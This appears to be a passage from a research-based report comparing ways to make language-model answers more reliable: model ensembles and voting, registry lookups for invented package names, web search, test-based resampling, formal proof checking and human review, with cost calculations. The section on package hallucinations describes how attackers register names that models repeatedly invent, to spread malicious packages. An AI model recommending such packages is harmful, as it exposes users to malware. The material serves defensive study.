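| | Errors in pattern 1 | Errors in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and C | A |
| Question 3 | B and C | B |
| Question 4 | none | C |
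| All-wrong rate | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 25% | 75% |

In both patterns, each model misses two of the four questions and each pair misses one together. This is the overlap expected if their errors were independent, so the correlation between every pair's errors is zero. In pattern 1, a perfect router could get all four questions right, but a vote gets only one right. In pattern 2, a vote gets three right, which is the most any method of selecting among the models' answers can achieve. The all-wrong rate therefore limits how much selection can improve accuracy, but doesn't determine whether a vote will achieve any of that improvement.

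On Chen's competition mathematics problems, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time. All 67 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers could have added at most 11.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 5.2% figure is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The estimate may also be too high. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) sampled 12 answers from one model, Qwen3-235B, to each of the 500 problems in the same benchmark, MATH-500. At least one answer was right for 98.6% of the problems, or all but seven. Chen's pool includes a version of the same model, so it would be surprising if all 67 models had really failed on 17 of 330 problems. Chen acknowledges that the grading program can penalise wordy answers. If it rejected correct answers to nine or ten problems, that alone would explain why the rate was 5.2% instead of the 2.3% that pairwise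 correlations predicted.

Two other estimates come from even fewer failures. All 18 models in one test failed five of 63 hard programming problems, or 7.9%. When 18 models answered graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all of them missed ten of 79, or 12.7%. Five language models graded the science answers by majority vote. The share of questions that every model missed would have been 3.8% if one grader's approval had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had needed to approve. Chen excluded models designed mainly for long reasoning, which might solve some of these problems.

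Even when some model has the right answer, a router may not be able to identify that model. On a mixture of easier tests, Chen's perfect selector would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. A router trained on past results gained only about half a point, and the margin of error included zero. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the same model, the strongest one, for every question. A question's wording may reveal little about which of several good models will happen to get it right.

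### Choosing answers by agreement

The best recent evidence for combining models comes from Liu, who had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem independently, and Liu selected the solution that matched their most common answer.

Liu compared this with four verifiers, which are models that developers train to score solutions. The table uses the best-performing verifier on each test.

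| Method of selection | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best trained verifier | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The panel did at least as well as the best verifier on every test, and it needed no training data. Its leads were small, though. On AIME 2025 it was ahead by one problem out of 30, and chance could explain both that lead and the ones on MATH-500 and GPQA. The GPQA science scores are low by current standards, given that Chen's best model got 84.6% on multiple-choice questions from the same test. Something in Liu's set-up probably held the models back on those questions.

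The panel's advantage over repeated sampling is larger, at six problems on AIME 2024. Part of this advantage could come from adding better models, since a panel member stronger than Qwen would improve the panel's choice even if the models' errors were closely correlated. Liu checked this by comparing groups of the same size and average accuracy. On AIME 2024, groups of different models still beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points, or about four or five problems.

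Mathematics suits this method because wrong answers can take many forms. Suppose all four models get a problem wrong, and each has a 50% chance of making the most popular mistake. All four will make it 6% of the time, but if the chance is 90%, they will do so 66% of the time. Liu found that all four models agreed on the same wrong answer on none of the 60 AIME problems and 0.4% of MATH-500, but on 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Errors in the answer key may account for some of the MMLU-Pro cases.

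As a result, the reliability of unanimous answers varies by subject. The panel was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, its unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time. Someone who uses agreement to decide which answers to trust would first need to check how often it predicts correct answers on similar questions.

Checking for agreement can also save money by reducing the number of model calls. Liu asked two models first and consulted the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

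### Learning which models to trust

A simple vote gives every model the same weight. A program could instead use past questions to learn which models to weight more heavily, but Kohli found little benefit from this. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, and the best stable method closed only about a tenth of the gap on any dataset.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports a larger gain. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. A separate program learned to predict which answer was right, using features such as how similar the answers were, how confident each model was and how well it had done on that kind of question. The program was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model on each test and 52.2% for a majority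 vote.

This is weak evidence because the tests used only 200 questions each and the models are small and old. Kallem describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. If some questions appeared in both the training and test sets, the program could have learned their answers. The program would also need new labelled examples whenever one of the models changed.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested ways of combining forecasts from different models, including learned weights. Fifteen models estimated the probability of events from a prediction market, and Douven tested the combined estimates on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. He scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

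The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, which is worse than the score of about 0.25 from always answering 50%. A simple statistical model that learned a weight for each language model scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model. But most of the improvement over the plain average could come from learning to give the models' forecasts little weight and stay close to 50%.

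The learned weights did extract some information. In 63% of comparisons between an event that happened and one that didn't, the statistical model assigned the higher probability to the event that happened, while the plain average did no better than chance. The statistical model also tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate ones. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its errors are predictable and different from the others', but learning how to use it requires enough past results.

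### When a group beats its best member

An ordinary vote improves on its best member only when the members are about equally accurate. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, two others are right on 70%, and all three err independently. Their majority is right on 86.8%, so the best model would do better alone. The vote matches the best model if the other two are right on 75%, and reaches 92.8% if they are right on 80%. If the models' errors are correlated, the weaker models usually have to be more accurate than this for the vote to match the best model.

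In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, which beat 11 of them but fell short of the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). The models' unequal accuracy probably explains much of that gap, as the weakest scored 57.7% and the average was about 75%. A lawyer who knew that Gemini was the best would lose about six points by using the vote instead, but one who would otherwise pick a model at random would gain almost ten on average.

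Only 1.6% of the questions on that test were missed by every model, but this is poor evidence that the group had knowledge the vote couldn't use. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would all miss a question only 1.3% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two depended on a document that the models didn't have, and another had an option that gave the same figure as both thirty percent and 10%.

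Chen compared the majority vote with the best member in each of the 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority was ten points less accurate than the best member on hard questions and two points less accurate on easier ones. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best one. Mixing models improved accuracy by an average of 2.7 points on hard multiple-choice questions. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was two points and could have been due to chance.

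Combining models is therefore most likely to help when several are about equally good and their wrong answers differ, or when nobody knows which model is best. If the models are unequal, a user needs labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each one, and those examples might show that the best model should be used alone.

Combining models' answers also can't make up for facts that none of the models has stored. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, studied a related method in one small model, which processed each prompt in several parallel streams, trained to differ from one another, and merged the results. With the best number of streams for each test, scores on six hallucination tests rose by an average of 14.6%. But a single stream did best on three of four tests of factual knowledge.

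## When to use a larger model and when to add an external check

Voting and cross-checking can't correct a mistake that every model makes. An external check sometimes can, because its own errors have different causes.

Some checks are only partly external. If a model misreads a task and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass because the tests contain the same misreading. A web search may return a page that repeats a misconception the model learned in training. When choosing a check, it helps to ask whether the same mistake could affect both the model's answer and the check.

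### Packages that don't exist

Invented package names show what size can and can't fix. *Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 impossible coding requests. Some requests are for things a known theorem rules out, while others name a package or feature that sounds real but isn't. One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an invented JavaScript package. Of the 17 models, 16 responded as if the package existed, including the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

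| Hallucination rate, by model size | Up to 7 billion | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible packages and features that don't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks explain the important theorems, and one theorem rules out many requests, whereas no text explains that the package dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. A model would have to know the real packages well enough to recognize that this isn't one of them, and npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, has about 4.2 million names. Models did much better with misspelled names of real packages, catching 86%, presumably because they knew the correct spelling.

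The comparison by size is imperfect because the models with up to 32 billion parameters were compressed and the larger ones were not. But the two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, show a similar pattern. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% compared with 30%) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% compared with 79%). One large model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on only 31% of the plausible inventions, but it sometimes used its entire output limit on reasoning and gave no answer.

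These requests also contain the false name, so they test whether a model notices a user's mistake. Models invent names much less often when they answer ordinary coding questions. Churilov tested five models from 2025 and 2026 and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The best model in a 2024 study that used the same questions had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models have barely improved. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also invented slightly fewer names than the larger Sonnet 4.6.

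### What a registry lookup misses

A program can look up every package name in the registry before anyone installs the package. This catches invented names, however convincing they sound, unless someone has registered them.

But if an attacker has already registered the invented name, the lookup will find that the package exists. The attack works best with names that models invent repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find many of the names that models repeat by running the same prompt several times.

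An early demonstration suggested that programmers would install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, huggingface-cli. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, although some may have been automated.

Registrations by others still seem to be uncommon. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Churilov had accidentally published the list of 104 names that all five models invented. Only one of those was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

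A lookup can also find the wrong package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, the Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, including pil and faiss. Some of these may not be mistakes, because Python programs correctly import the Pillow package under the name PIL. Only an instruction to install "pil" would be wrong. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions for this reason.

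Raj and Sahu therefore added a classifier that examines a package's name and registry record. Their full system, which also retries and then switches to a stronger model, produced code without invented packages in 76% of runs. A company could instead allow only packages on an approved list, which is safer but requires someone to keep the list current.

Other methods try to stop the model from inventing package names. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the names as the model writes them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving eight models relevant information from an outside source reduced the share of invented packages among their Python suggestions from 24.7% to 11.5%. The lookup is still useful after this step because more than one in ten suggested packages did not exist.

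A registry lookup cannot check what a model claims its code does. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 43% of the hallucinations were in code that could run, where the false part was a comment, a name or the explanation. This happened even with some requests for fictional packages, when a model wrote ordinary code and gave it the fictional name.

### The same model with and without search

For most factual questions, the web is the closest thing to a registry. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions each. In the first three subjects, models had to cite sources, and an automated judge opened those sources to check whether they existed and supported the claims. For programming, it measured the share of answers that contained an error such as an invented package or function.

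| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research papers | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

For Claude models, adding search lowered the average hallucination rate more than switching to a larger model did. Without search, the rate was about 20 points lower for Opus, the largest model in the family, than for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Adding search to Opus lowered it by another 30 points. But search did not lower the rate for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Opus on programming.

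The rates are high partly because a true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it. The judge also used web search, which may have made claims from web pages easier to confirm. Newer models may do better.

Search works much better on short questions with well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. Search also works much better on biographies. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates between 3.7% and 37.7% for seven models on the FActScore prompts. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, shows rates between 1.0% and 5.7% for five of those models.

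### Real citations for false claims

In answers about research papers, Fan and colleagues also distinguished wrong references from correct ones that don't support the model's claims.

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 52% |

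With search, nearly all the references were real, but GPT-5.2's sources didn't support about half of its claims. One reason is that the models could often find a paper but couldn't open the PDF. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions are supposed to have answers that don't change over time.

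Confirming that a cited paper exists, like looking up a package name, exposes complete inventions, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim. In law, too, a model may cite a real case for something the court did not decide.

### What search and databases still require of the model

A model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which stands for Model Context Protocol when the subject is AI tools. A model that interprets it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing and may find nothing useful.

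A model with web search also has to use the results well. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models detect and correct hallucinations, and found that web search helped weaker models more than stronger ones. But a weaker model with search could still do worse than a top model without it. So search can replace some of the knowledge a larger model stores, but not its ability to judge what it finds.

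Sometimes a model should say that the documents don't contain the answer. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), models had a collection of documents and were asked about facts missing from it. GLM-4.5 made up answers to 2% of these questions, and Llama 3.1 70B to 39%. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, made up answers to 18%, compared with 16% for a Qwen3 model half its size.

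Databases have a similar weakness. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore data, including hospital records, and report what they found. Some queries returned only a limited number of rows, so the lists of patients' drugs were incomplete. Models then added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the patient's condition, mixing guesses with correct data from the database. Such errors were rare, at about 4% of findings for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second program could catch them by comparing each drug with the complete record.

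### Tests and repeated attempts

A programmer can test a program by running it on examples with known results, and can have a model try again until its program passes. If the tests were perfect, a cheap model with enough attempts could match an expensive one on any problem the cheap model sometimes solves.

Real tests accept some wrong programs, however, and more attempts give the model more chances to produce one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the result. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted programs at random, the chance that it submits a right one is

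(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted programs that are right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and the tests accept every right program and 10% of wrong ones. Then *a* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.28. The chance of submitting a right program is 20% with one attempt, 58% with five, and never more than 71%, however many attempts the model makes. A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would do better without any tests.

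Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They selected programs using a coding benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much more thorough set to check which were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

More attempts can even do harm. A model needs many attempts mainly on problems it rarely solves, and its accepted programs are most likely to be wrong on those problems. If the model above were right only 1% of the time, just 9% of its accepted programs would be correct. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one.

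The tests also miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had more trouble with false passes, but the two studies use different denominators, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

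| Out of 1,000 attempts (invented figures) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong but accepted | 45 (5% of wrong programs) | 30 (30% of wrong programs) |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 31% | 3% |

The stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, but a program that passes is much more likely to be correct if the stronger model wrote it. Its errors may come mainly from the problems with the weakest tests because it solves most of the others, so they aren't necessarily subtler than the weaker model's.

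### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false passes. In Iyengar's formula, *a* then equals *s*, and the limit is 100%. A model can fail thousands of times and waste only computing power, because the checker will reject every failed attempt.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof checked in the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a separate refutation in which an internal Claude model found the main algorithm without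 human help.

In this case, the stronger model found the algorithm and Lean checked the argument. Lean couldn't have found the algorithm, and a weaker model with Lean would probably have produced only rejected attempts. Without a checker, mathematicians would have had to examine every step of a surprising argument from a kind of system that sometimes makes things up.

The checker doesn't establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve a 3-SAT problem with *n* true-or-false variables grows at least as fast as 2<sup>δ*n*</sup> for some fixed δ above zero. Refuting it requires a faster method for every such δ, however small. If someone accidentally wrote "for some δ below 1" in the formal statement, Lean would still accept a valid proof, but the proof would establish only that 3-SAT can be solved faster than by trying every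 combination, which computer scientists have known for decades. The definition of a computing step also matters, because an algorithm could look fast if the definition let it do a huge calculation in one step.

People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. A checker can also contain a bug, though the bug would be unrelated to the cause of a model's mistake.

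### Human review

A person who checks an answer against original sources can catch errors that automated checks miss, such as a real paper that doesn't support a claim. But this is slow: when Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, it took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim. The two postgraduates also disagreed on 7.5% of the judgements about whether a source supported a claim.

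A reviewer who only judges whether an answer sounds right is a much weaker check, because people often accept wrong answers and the reviewer may believe the same popular misconception that the model repeats. Human review is most useful when the reviewer has the sources, time to read them and a short list of claims to check.

### What a check is worth

Whether to pay for a check depends on how often the model is wrong, how much an undetected error costs, and how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a company needs 1,000 answers and can choose between two models. The smaller one costs 1 cent per answer and is wrong 10% of the time, while the larger one costs 5 cents per answer and is wrong 5% of the time.

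The company can also buy a check for 10 cents per answer. It flags 80% of the small model's errors, 60% of the larger model's, and 5% of right answers. An employee spends $2 worth of time on each flagged answer and always ends up with the right one.

| Per 1,000 answers | Flagged | Undetected errors | Total cost if each undetected error costs $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | none | 100 | $110 | $1,010 | $10,010 |
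| Larger model | none | 50 | $100 | $550 | $5,050 |
| Small model with check | 125 | 20 | $380 | $560 | $2,360 |
| Larger model with check | 77.5 | 20 | $325 | $505 | $2,305 |

If an undetected error costs $1, the larger model alone is cheapest. Adding the check to it saves money once an undetected error costs more than $8.50. With the check, both models leave 20 errors undetected, but the larger one is still slightly cheaper because the employee has fewer flagged answers to review. But if errors cost $100 each and the check caught fewer than about 59% of the larger model's errors, the small model with the check would cost less.

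False alarms matter more as models improve. If the larger model were wrong 1% of the time, the check would flag about 50 right answers and six wrong ones. An undetected error would have to cost about $35 before the check paid for itself. An employee might also stop taking the flags seriously after finding that eight out of nine were false.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers does more damage if nobody reviews the rejections. In Iyengar's example, an AI agent repaired 32.5% of software faults on its first attempt. When a checker could reject a repair and the agent couldn't try again, the share fell to 25.1% because the checker rejected good repairs. That checker was a language model, but an overly strict external test would have the same effect.

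The cost of a check varies widely. Looking up a package name costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even if invented names are rare. If a reviewer who earns $30 an hour spends five minutes checking a claim by hand, that check costs $2.50. If 5% of claims are wrong and the reviewer catches them all, each error found costs $50. That may be reasonable for a court filing, but not for a casual question about a film.

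### Tasks without an external check

Some answers can't be checked against anything when the user needs them. Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens, though a record of past forecasts shows how far to trust the next one. No database contains what was said at a private meeting if nobody wrote it down. Experts can argue about why a war began, what a poem means or which strategy a company should choose, but no test settles these questions. It also takes judgement to decide whether a formal statement captures the question a mathematician meant to ask.

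For these tasks, a user can choose a better model, compare several models or prefer one that admits uncertainty, though all of these methods have limits. It often helps to identify the parts of an answer that can be checked. A lawyer can read every case that an argument cites, even though they can't look up whether the argument will persuade a judge. An investor who can't verify a forecast of next year's sales can still compare last year's figures with the company's accounts.
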